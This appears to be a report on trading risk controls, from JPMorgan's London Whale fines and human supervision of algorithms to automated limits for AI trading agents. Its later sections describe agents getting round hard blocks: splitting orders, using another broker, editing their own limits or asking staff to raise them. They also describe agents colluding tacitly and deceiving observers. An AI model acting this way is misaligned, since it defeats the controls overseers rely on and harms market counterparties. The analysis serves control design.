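Regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million in September 2013. The OCC imposed $300 million, the SEC and the Federal Reserve $200 million each, and Britain's FCA £137.6 million. The OCC found unsafe practices in how the bank oversaw the portfolio, managed its risk and valued it. The SEC's case was mainly about the false valuations and the failure to tell the board's audit committee about them promptly. JPMorgan admitted the facts in that case. In October the CFTC fined the bank another $100 million because its traders had recklessly sold about $7 billion of protection on one index in a single day.

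The fines came to about a sixth of the trading loss. None was for the temporary increase in the VaR limit itself, which does not seem to have broken any rule. The Senate subcommittee also criticised the OCC for not following up the reports of breaches it received in early 2012.

### Who could change what

Iksil could not raise the VaR limit, and neither could Drew alone, so the common summary that the traders were allowed to raise their own limits is not quite right for VaR. The request went to the two most senior people who could have refused it, neither of whom worked for the CIO. They were a weak check because they depended on the CIO's account of the breach, including its promise that a better model was coming.

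The Chief Investment Office (CIO) had more power over how the bank measured the office's risk. One of its employees built the model, its staff ran the spreadsheets, and its traders supplied the valuations. An independent group reviewed the model, but its job was to judge whether the method was sound. Apparently nobody had the job of deciding whether a unit in breach of its limit should be allowed to switch models that week.

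JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) could exceed its CS01 limit without anyone's permission by continuing to trade. This is the biggest difference from a pre-trade control. A hard block keeps rejecting an order that exceeds the limit until someone with authority changes the limit, so the order stays blocked if everyone is busy or undecided, whereas JPMorgan's traders could continue in the same circumstances. Even the Citigroup trader who overrode hundreds of warnings in 2022 had to click through them, a step the CIO's traders did not have to take.

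FINRA now expects US brokers to approve temporary changes to their credit and capital thresholds, record the reasons and restore the old values afterwards. It also recommends training traders on how to ask for an increase. These expectations are based on Rule 15c3-5, which would not have applied to the CIO's privately negotiated trades.

FINRA's expectations are sensible, but JPMorgan's increase in the bank-wide VaR limit would have met most of them. Senior people approved it in writing, the request included a reason, and the limit returned to its old value on the planned date. FINRA's summary does not include a requirement that the approver be independent of the requester, but independence alone would not have been enough at JPMorgan.

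A condition on how VaR was measured would have helped more. Dimon could have given the CIO until January 31 to get back under $95 million as calculated by the old model. With a VaR of $132 million on January 27, the CIO would have had to sell or ask again, and someone might have asked why the figure was still rising. Selling would have cost perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, but the portfolio was then much smaller than it became by the end of March.

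Brokers can weaken a pre-trade credit check in the same way. In the earlier example of a customer with a $10 million threshold, the software rejected a $600,000 order because it already counted $9.6 million of exposure. If the broker lowers the estimated chance that the customer's open orders will trade from 20% to 10%, the exposure falls to $9.1 million and the same order passes. Raising the threshold by $500,000 would also let it pass. FINRA's findings on approval and reversal mention only changes to the threshold, not to such estimates.

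## Traders as supervisors of algorithms

JPMorgan's managers had weeks to deal with the London Whale's positions, but a trader supervising a fast algorithm may have minutes or less, and the program keeps sending orders during that time. Since the late 1990s, anthropologists and sociologists have observed what people do inside trading firms as software takes over the trading. Their studies help show whether watching a program can replace approving its orders.

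### Inside the trading rooms

The anthropologist Caitlin Zaloom worked as a clerk at the Chicago Board of Trade and then as a trader in a London dealing room during the dot-com era. Culley (2024) writes in *The practical consequences of the transformation of the UK fixed income, currency, and commodity markets* that Zaloom found quiet, solitary office work was displacing the "violent hypermasculinity" of the pits. Screens had replaced the pit, but the London traders still decided on each trade themselves.

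The sociologists Daniel Beunza and David Stark spent three years observing arbitrage traders at an investment bank. In papers from 2004 and 2012, they describe how these traders used models to question their own bets. Suppose one company offers $50 a share for another, whose shares trade at $46 and would fall to $30 if the deal failed. The $46 price implies a (46 − 30) ÷ (50 − 30), or 80%, chance of success. A trader who had estimated 95% would ask what everyone else was worried about. This check caught mistakes, but if most traders had overlooked the same problem, they all took false reassurance from the price.

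That bank arranged its trading room so that people would talk to each other. Lange (2016), in *Organizational Ignorance*, found the opposite at five high-frequency trading firms. Traders sat in near silence, some behind partitions, with filters on their screens so that nobody beside them could read the code. The study draws on visits to the firms, which lasted from a few hours to six weeks, and on 82 interviews with traders, lawyers, compliance officers and technology suppliers.

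In *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity*, Christian Borch and Lange drew on similar observations and on how-to books for traders. Supporters of high-frequency trading say that algorithms are more rational and less emotional than people. Borch and Lange argue that people still matter but the job now calls for a different kind of trader. If the supporters are right, a trader who supervises an algorithm needs the discipline to let it keep running when it loses money, as well as the nerve to stop it.

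MacKenzie (2014) argues in *A Sociology of Algorithms* that a trading program cannot be understood in isolation, because exchanges, regulators and rival programs all shape what it does. He interviewed 43 people in high-frequency trading and 44 others. Min and Borch drew on interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, but concentrated on Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that mainly trades futures in Chicago, using a machine-learning system that generates its own strategies. They visited the firm three times, interviewed 18 of its staff and read internal incident reports.

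All of these researchers depended on what firms let them see. At least at first, Lange could not watch traders during the busiest hours. Lange also merged several firms into one account to protect people's identities, so readers cannot tell how many of the five worked in a particular way. Tyler's managers agreed to be named, possibly because they hoped to set a standard for the industry, which suggests the firm is not typical. Visits and interviews can show how supervisors work, but not how often they catch a fault. Most of this fieldwork is also at least five years old.

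### The working day

Before the market opens, a supervisor starts the programs and checks their connections to the exchange and the firm's record of its positions. During trading, the supervisor watches orders, positions and messages on a screen and responds to automated alerts. A trader whose program quotes prices may widen the spread or stop quoting a stock after hearing a rumour of a takeover bid, because the program's settings are meant for an ordinary day.

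At the firms Lange studied, a separate risk and capital team set price limits and the losses at which a program had to stop. Many traders wrote code or had colleagues write it. On one visit, Lange had to wait because a trader was busy coding for someone else.

The hardest decision is when to switch a program off. Min and Borch found that firms routinely press the kill switch when losses become excessive. Afterwards the staff have to explain what happened. At Tyler, they wrote an incident report and met to look for the cause.

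Traders also try to find out what their competitors are doing, because the order book shows orders but not the reasons for them. Lange observed a job interview in which a group asked a programmer which order types his current employer used and how long it held its positions. The programmer had signed a confidentiality agreement, but the head of algorithmic trading dismissed it as unenforceable.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

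To do an approver's job, a supervisor has to notice that a program is misbehaving, understand enough to decide what to do, and act before it does much damage. Unlike an approver, who can hold an order while thinking about it, a supervisor has to think while the program keeps trading, unless it stops first.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge doubted that people could supervise automated systems well. Her 1983 paper, "Ironies of Automation", was about industrial control rooms and aircraft. She argued that the more advanced a control system becomes, the more important the human operator's contribution seems to be. Designers automate whatever they can and leave operators the problems that the designers could not foresee, which are often the hardest. Operators also get less practice, because the machine does the routine work. *Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) applies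 Bainbridge's paper to high-frequency trading.

Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. A US trading day lasts six and a half hours. Automated alerts can help, but the supervisor still has to respond to them. At Citigroup in 2022, the monitoring desk received 284 alerts and did not pass them on.

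In 2021 Culley interviewed 35 people, mostly at British investment firms, technology vendors, consultancies and regulators. They understood some of the technical rules on algorithms well, but Culley also reports potential fatigue, complacency and pressure on costs. In 2026 the FCA was still finding previously unnoticed gaps in banks' monitoring.

An experiment from March 2012 illustrates how easily people can miss a fault. Human volunteers and trading programs traded in a small artificial market, and a bug made the programs trade at prices far from where supply and demand balanced. Nobody noticed the bug until the researchers analysed the data afterwards, even though the market was far simpler than a real exchange. The experiment did not test supervision, though, and someone whose only job was to look for bad prices might well have spotted the problem.

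A manager at an electronic market maker told Culley that a program could make systematic errors that looked immaterial one at a time but mattered a great deal in total. A person reading individual orders would miss these errors. A supervisor who can see the whole day's trading has a better chance of catching them, so supervision may work better than approval for errors of this kind.

### Programs that nobody fully knows

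Lange often asked traders how their own systems worked and was told "That I don't know". A lawyer who worked for such firms explained that the traders might really not know, although their answer had at first looked like secrecy.

The fastest firms used what Lange calls a vertical model. A trader devised a strategy and gave pieces of it to developers, and someone else assembled the system. The developers might work for several traders and saw only part of each strategy. One trader compared the work to a jigsaw puzzle with no picture. A supplier said that even the head of trading sometimes did not know what an algorithm was doing. In the less secretive horizontal model, a small team knew the whole strategy, but any member could take it to a competitor. Firms with simple, fast strategies preferred the vertical model because a rival could easily copy their code.

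This arrangement protects a firm from theft but makes supervision harder. The risk team can see that a price is outside its permitted range without knowing the strategy. But suppose a program that normally makes money has lost £50,000 by noon. The cause could be bad luck or a coding error, and a supervisor who has seen only part of the program has little information for telling which.

Compliance officers are even further from the code. In *Squaring the speed of light*, Lenglet and Mol (2016) studied how a French brokerage turned European directives into everyday practice, focusing on a tool called the Blackbox. Lenglet's earlier work dealt with conflicting ideas within a single firm of what an algorithm is. A compliance officer may see possible manipulation in a burst of cancelled orders that a developer considers efficient trading. Compliance staff find such disagreements harder to settle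 when they have limited technical knowledge, which the FCA criticised at some firms in 2025.

A 2013 German law seems to have helped with this. It requires firms to tag each order with the algorithm that produced it, so regulators can ask about a particular program. Min and Borch report that the sociologist Nathan Coombs found the rule gave compliance officers more power inside their firms and brought them closer to the trading, though he acknowledged that the regulators he interviewed might have had too favourable a view of their own work.

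The problem is worse when a broker supervises algorithms that belong to its clients. Culley interviewed 16 people about trading on the London Metal Exchange, where some brokers let clients connect their own programs. Those clients may pass the access on to others, and a former regulator said there could be three or four firms between the broker and the person trading. "It terrifies me if I'm honest," he told Culley. Brokers collected information about clients' trading, but no interviewee reported visiting clients or training them to use algorithms. At least one broker had stopped offering direct access, partly because of the algorithms in the market.

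Knight Capital's accident shows how hard it can be to diagnose a program from its trades. Baxter and Cartlidge relied on an outside analysis of trading data recorded to the millisecond. The analysts saw a program repeatedly buying at the higher quoted price and selling at the lower one, and concluded that Knight had released its testing software by mistake. The SEC later found that Knight had failed to replace old code on one server. The analysts had described the trading pattern well but misidentified its cause, even though they had much more time than anyone at Knight.

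A supervisor does not need to know why a program is misbehaving to stop it. At Knight, an immediate shutdown would have been better than a diagnosis that took an hour, even a good one. Knowing the cause matters more when the signs are ambiguous, because a firm that stops its programs at every odd trade will lose business and may leave positions unhedged. It also matters after the shutdown, when someone has to decide what to do with the shares.

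Bainbridge warned that the first people to supervise an automated process bring skills from doing the work by hand, but the next generation may not have them. In one possible example, a few specialists still working at the New York Stock Exchange during the Flash Crash of May 2010 reduced some of the turmoil, according to research by MacKenzie that Min and Borch cite. A trader who has only watched programs would probably find it harder to trade by hand.

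### Half an hour at Tyler Capital

In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both transatlantic cables that linked Tyler's London office to its trading system near Chicago. The network company had laid the cables far apart so that one accident would not cut both. The trading system was in the exchange's data centre and kept working normally, but the staff in London could no longer watch its orders closely.

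Staff learned from an automated alert that the connection had failed, and the head of trading took charge under a procedure the firm had already prepared. The staff contacted the network company and the exchange and switched to the exchange's manual monitoring tool. Because the tool was slightly slower than the lost connection, the head of trading judged it inadequate and pressed the kill switch, although the program was working correctly.

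When the network returned about 12 hours later, the staff checked the whole system and every order, and kept a backup connection running for another 12 hours. They then met to discuss the cause and how well they had responded. The staff had stopped trading because they could not monitor it well enough, which is the best evidence in these studies that a firm can supervise algorithms carefully.

In the autumn of 2018 Tyler also hired a US law firm to run a simulated disaster in which Tyler's strategies interacted badly, built up huge positions and set off a market panic while the usual monitoring was broken. The programmers had to loosen some of the system's controls to make the disaster possible. Staff then had to answer the sort of questions a regulator would ask. The lawyers, whom Tyler was paying, called the protections extremely strong, but Tyler still tightened some of its monitoring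 procedures.

However, even this unusually careful firm took almost 30 minutes to press the kill switch. At the average rate of Knight's accident, a faulty program could have built up about $4.4 billion of unwanted positions in that time and lost around $300 million. The comparison is a little unfair to Tyler, because its program was working and Min and Borch think most firms would react much faster to a critical fault. But a firm under pressure would have less information, and its staff would have more to disagree about.

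Supervisors cannot match the speed of algorithms by being more alert. The fastest human reaction, to a sudden sound, takes about 140 milliseconds, according to MacKenzie's *How to make money in microseconds* in the London Review of Books. He also describes bursts of thousands of orders and cancellations in one company's shares that start abruptly and stop after a minute or two. A supervisor could see such a burst, but it might well end before anyone had worked out which program was involved.

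The field evidence therefore supports human supervision mainly for slow problems, such as a program that no longer reflects market conditions or a connection that has failed while trading continues normally. When a fault is fast, software has to stop the program, and a person can then decide whether to restart it. Min and Borch similarly conclude that careful organisations need both automated and fast human responses.

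### Normal accidents and high reliability

Researchers disagree about how much good supervision can achieve in a system like this. Charles Perrow developed normal-accident theory, which fits Knight's case well, from his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In the theory, complex interactions are those that operators do not expect or cannot see, and tight coupling leaves operators little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have a serious accident however well people run it. Extra safety devices may make one more likely by creating new interactions or making people overconfident.

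High-reliability theory came from studies of organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. Its supporters attribute the low number of accidents to staff who report small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations and practise recovering from trouble. They also point out that when something goes wrong, the person who knows most about it takes charge, whatever their rank. Tyler's response to the cut cables fits this description closely.

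The secretive firms in Lange's study fit the high-reliability model much less well. *It's time to step it up*, a paper on safety investigations in healthcare, lists overlapping skills, tasks and responsibilities, and room to exchange information, among the reasons for high reliability. A firm that hides most of its code from most of its staff gives up much of that overlap. Most classic high-reliability organisations are public bodies with little competition, so they do not have to worry about an employee taking their methods to a rival. But the owners of a small trading firm often risk their own money, which gives them a strong reason to be careful.

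After an accident, a follower of Perrow would examine how the system's parts were connected, while a high-reliability researcher would ask why staff had missed the early signs. Both approaches can be applied to Knight's accident, so it doesn't show which theory is right. Ten years without an accident at a firm wouldn't show this either, because the firm may have been well run or lucky.

Min and Borch use both theories. They think better habits can prevent many failures inside a firm, while the market as a whole remains prone to normal accidents. They cite research estimating about 14 small flash crashes in US markets on an average trading day.

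Careful behaviour by individual firms can make a market accident worse, as it did when market makers withdrew during the crash of May 6, 2010. Late data prompted some of those withdrawals. The New York Stock Exchange's direct data feeds were about 0.008 seconds late on average, but its data for the public feed ran more than 20 seconds late for several stocks. Many firms' programs compared the two feeds and stopped trading because they did not match. Staff of the CFTC and the SEC did not think these pauses played a dominant role, while Aldrich and colleagues considered the data problem a critical part of the crash.

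Tyler followed the same principle when it stopped trading because it could not monitor its program properly. One medium-sized firm can stop trading without much effect on prices. If several large market makers had relied on the same cables and rule, they would all have withdrawn at about the same time.

Min and Borch suggest requiring market makers to stay in the market more of the time, including when prices are moving against them. The existing obligations are weak: the London Stock Exchange's standard agreement requires derivatives market makers to be present for only half of a normal trading day, and CME Amsterdam excuses them when prices are extremely volatile. A stricter rule would sometimes conflict with the kill switch, as Min and Borch acknowledge. An exchange would have to decide in advance whether a firm that can no longer tell what its own program is doing may stop quoting, and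 for how long.

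## Whether automated limits can replace human approval of AI trading agents

In *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human in the loop for everything an AI agent does "is unlikely to be realistic" (Breeden, 2026). An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions, usually using a language model like those behind chatbots. A trading agent might read company news, decide that a share is underpriced and send an order to buy it.

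In trading, Breeden worried most that many agents might react to the same information in the same way and make a bad day in the markets worse. She suggested studying market-wide guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

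Breeden still says a human must be responsible for AI models, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. She compared the models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. A person can be responsible for an agent without approving its orders, much as a chief executive certifies risk controls under Rule 15c3-5.

### Few firms let agents trade

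Breeden said trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, supports this. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that answered every question.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
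| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act alone, except that some actions need human approval | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement | 2% |

Two percent of the 105 firms is about two firms. At most 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades or starting payments. The answers were self-reported, and the firms were not a representative sample of British finance.

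*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, cites the Financial Times in reporting that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades. Human traders expect this caution to last. They told St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but the survey also supports their view.

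Officials have become more worried. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

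There is little evidence yet to test these warnings. The Bank told Parliament in April that it was not taking a "wait-and-see" approach and was running simulations to look for herding (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)). One is Project Logos, run with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks. The BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios alongside managers that follow simple rules. Researchers can see whether the language models make more similar decisions, and under what conditions. The partners also plan to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour, but they had published no results by June, and the project was still running in November.

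### Approval is still possible for slow agents

Breeden is surely right about agent actions as a whole, but a firm could still have a person approve the orders of many trading agents. A language model often takes several seconds to reason through a decision, so it can't compete in races that last microseconds even without waiting for approval.

If an agent managing a portfolio proposes 20 parent orders a day, an employee who spends five minutes reviewing each one needs 100 minutes. At $100 an hour, each review costs about $8, or 0.3 of a basis point on a $287,000 order. A firm with 1,000 such agents would need about 208 reviewers working eight-hour days, and the labour cost that ended human approval of child orders would become a problem again.

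The reviewer's attention would probably fail earlier. If 199 of every 200 proposals are sensible, the reviewer may soon click through them as the Citigroup trader clicked through warnings. A firm that keeps human approval therefore also needs automated limits, and must know how well they work on an agent.

### What made limits work for orders

Automated limits suit trading orders unusually well because orders use a small, fixed set of terms. Before sending an order, a firm can estimate in money how much harm it might do. The firm can also cap its total losses, and the checks run where the trading program cannot change them.

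Software can check an AI agent's order against limits in the same way as a person's, because both specify a security, a side, a quantity, a price and an order type. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025), language models trading in a simulated stock market could explain their reasoning in ordinary language but had to submit their decisions in a standard format. A risk check could ignore the explanation and read only the order.

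*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a similar division of labour, in which one part of an agent reasons about the market and another turns its decisions into orders under risk constraints. In 80 of the studies, researchers tested agents whose decisions led to trades, usually simulated ones. Only 47 of the 80 explicitly accounted for transaction costs, so the literature is a poor guide to how these agents would perform in a real market.

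The estimate of harm also applies to AI agents. An order to buy 10,000 shares at up to $20.05 can cost at most $200,500 before fees, whether a person or a language model sent it. But this figure measures the firm's own risk and is of very little use for estimating harm to other traders.

The best argument for relying on limits is that a cap on losses can work even if nobody knows why a program is misbehaving. Such a cap could have worked at Knight Capital. An agent with $10 million that cannot borrow, sell short or trade derivatives can lose no more than $10 million, whatever its reasons for trading. Allowing short selling weakens the cap, because a $1 million short position loses $2 million if the share price triples.

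The separation between the program and its checks is much more doubtful with an AI agent. A conventional algorithm does not usually try to get around a hard block unless someone has programmed it to. An agent told to buy 60,000 shares might respond to a rejection by sending two orders for 30,000, as Citigroup's staff did with an order that an exchange had rejected in 2018. It might also use a second broker, whose credit limit does not count orders sent through the first, or buy futures instead. The agent could treat any of these as an ordinary way to finish the job.

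An agent that can write code or send messages might also change its own limit, by editing a settings file or asking an employee to raise it. Rule 15c3-5 offers some protection against a customer's agent, but a broker-dealer trading its own money would have to keep its thresholds on a system that its agent cannot access. It should also measure the agent's total position across every broker and market the agent uses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents, which is a good reason not to rely on the agent itself to stay within its limits.

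### Instructions, policies and numbers

A firm could instead tell the agent what it must not do. Lopez-Lira found that language models followed their assigned strategies consistently, but an agent that follows its instructions on 99.9% of orders and sends 10,000 orders a day would still break them about ten times a day. A hard block applies whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

Many instructions are hard to turn into a number. If a fund's policy forbids "large" positions in shares that are difficult to sell, a language model translating this into a limit might choose 5% of the portfolio or 10% of the share's average daily trading. For a $200 million fund and a share that trades $1 million a day, the first limit allows a position of $10 million and the second only $100,000. The first is a bad translation because it ignores how hard the share is to sell, but it looks normal in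 a list of limits.

A person can catch a mistaken limit by reviewing the number once, before the software starts enforcing it. If the agent instead interprets the policy afresh before each order, there is no fixed number to review and the agent is judging its own trades. Xia and colleagues also list "hallucination cascades" among the field's difficulties, in which something a model has made up misleads later steps. For example, an invented figure for daily trading could produce a limit that is wrong by a factor of ten.

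*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) considers rules in code necessary but not sufficient. Such rules restrict what a system may do, but they do not show whether the way it makes decisions has changed since the firm validated it. This can happen when a model keeps learning or when a vendor updates a licensed model. Vendor updates matter because outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey considered most important, and only 24% of firms said they understood such systems in depth.

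Aldridge and Krawciw propose a monitor that tracks how closely a strategy's decisions follow its costs and compares this with the level at validation. A firm can calculate an upper bound from costs and decisions alone, without seeing inside the model. They have demonstrated the method only on synthetic data. They also reject the idea that human discretion is the safe alternative, citing among other cases a $45 billion fund run by human judgment that had to sell its positions under pressure. In their view, automated trading can be safer than discretion, but only if the firm builds and maintains the controls.

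### Collusion without instructions

Of the risks Hall warns about, collusion is the hardest to address with either limits or instructions. Aldridge and Krawciw cite Dou and colleagues (2025), in which trading programs that learned by trial and error kept their profits above the competitive level without agreeing or communicating.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Two agents know that a share priced at $20.00 is worth $20.60. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price both pay by two cents.

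| Shares each agent buys | Price both pay | Profit of agent A | Profit of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 10,000 | $20.40 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 7,500 and 7,500 | $20.30 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| 10,000 (A) and 7,500 (B) | $20.35 | $2,500 | $1,875 |

Both agents earn more when both hold back, but each could earn more still by buying more while the other holds back. Suppose each has learned to buy 7,500 shares unless the price went above $20.30 last time, in which case it returns to 10,000. An agent that breaks the pattern gains $250 once and then earns $250 less each time the opportunity comes up, so the pattern can last. The pattern also keeps the price further from the share's true value, so those who sell to the agents receive less.

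No size limit would catch this collusion, because the colluding agents send smaller orders than the competing ones. A person approving each order would have no reason to refuse it either. Reading the agents' instructions would not reveal the collusion, because nobody told them to collude. Someone comparing both agents' trades over weeks might notice it, and an exchange or regulator is better placed to make that comparison than either firm.

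Agents can also cause trouble together without any strategy, just by selling at the same time. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation of two agents in a crowded trade, the risk of a joint drawdown, a fall in value that hits both, rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. The data were synthetic, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact figures. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee likewise thinks agents could strain markets even if each works as its owner intended (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)).

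A market-wide kill switch could interrupt a crowded sale. To stop only AI agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them, perhaps through tags like those German law already requires for algorithms. But if agents supplied many of the market's quotes, switching them all off would also remove many of the buyers, as happened when market makers withdrew during the Flash Crash. The existing halts are probably the better model because they stop everyone and do not depend on knowing who sent an order.

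### Bostrom on the Flash Crash

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the 2010 crash as an example in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. He concluded from it that simple programs can interact unexpectedly, and that a program will keep following an instruction after the assumption behind it has failed. The large seller's algorithm did this when it treated trading volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb.

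Bostrom also pointed out that automation helped end the crash. The Chicago exchange had programmed its pause in advance because trouble could develop too quickly for people to respond. Bostrom thought this foreshadowed a need for advanced AI to have pre-installed safety functions that act automatically, rather than depending on human supervision at the time.

The five-second pause probably supports Bostrom's case for installing safeguards in advance, but the market makers' automatic pauses were also programmed in advance, and they did harm. Installing a safeguard in advance is therefore not enough, because its effect depends on what other market participants' safeguards do at the same time.

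The exchange also had an easier task than controlling a very capable AI. It could define danger as a price movement of a certain size, and the selling program did not try to avoid the pause. A more capable agent might predict a halt and sell before it, as investors in China appear to have done in 2016. Bostrom does not think such restrictions would be enough for superintelligent machines, and later in the book he treats them as temporary and auxiliary measures at best.

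### Writing code and sending messages

Trading agents may also write programs and talk to other firms, and those actions lack most of the features that make orders easy to limit.

| Condition | Sending an order | Writing code | Sending a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed vocabulary | Yes | No | No, unless the firm imposes a form |
| Harm measurable in money beforehand | Mostly, for the firm itself | Rarely | Rarely |
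| Losses capped | Yes, with position limits and no short selling or derivatives | Only while the code runs in isolation | Rarely |
| Check outside the program's reach | Yes, if another firm or a separate system runs it | Doubtful, since the code might alter the check | Doubtful, since the message might persuade someone to change it |

A limit on how many lines an agent may change would not stop an edit as small as the one Knight's programmers made in 2005, when they moved a counter. Nobody could have estimated at the time how much that edit would cost. A firm can run an agent's code on a test system with no connection to the market, which limits the damage until release. Someone then has to approve the release, which brings back all the difficulties of approving a program.

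A message can even be a trade. An agent buying bonds might write to a dealer, "We'll take 10 million at 99.5", and commit its firm to paying $9.95 million without an order passing through the system that checks orders. Messages can also reveal a client's plans. Some Nasdaq dealers, for example, told rivals about customers' orders. Software can restrict how many messages an agent sends and to whom, but a fixed limit does not include the facts needed to judge whether a message is true or confidential. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. In a message no different in form from a correct one, the chatbot had wrongly said that he could claim a discount after travelling.

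Firms can recover some of the missing conditions by narrowing what an agent may do. The agent could fill in a request with a security, a quantity and a worst acceptable price instead of chatting with the bond dealer, and the firm's usual limits would apply. A person could approve any message that does not fit the form. The 22% of surveyed firms that require human approval for only some actions already use a version of this arrangement. However, an agent confined to a form cannot ask the dealer why the price has moved, the way a trader who knows the dealer can.
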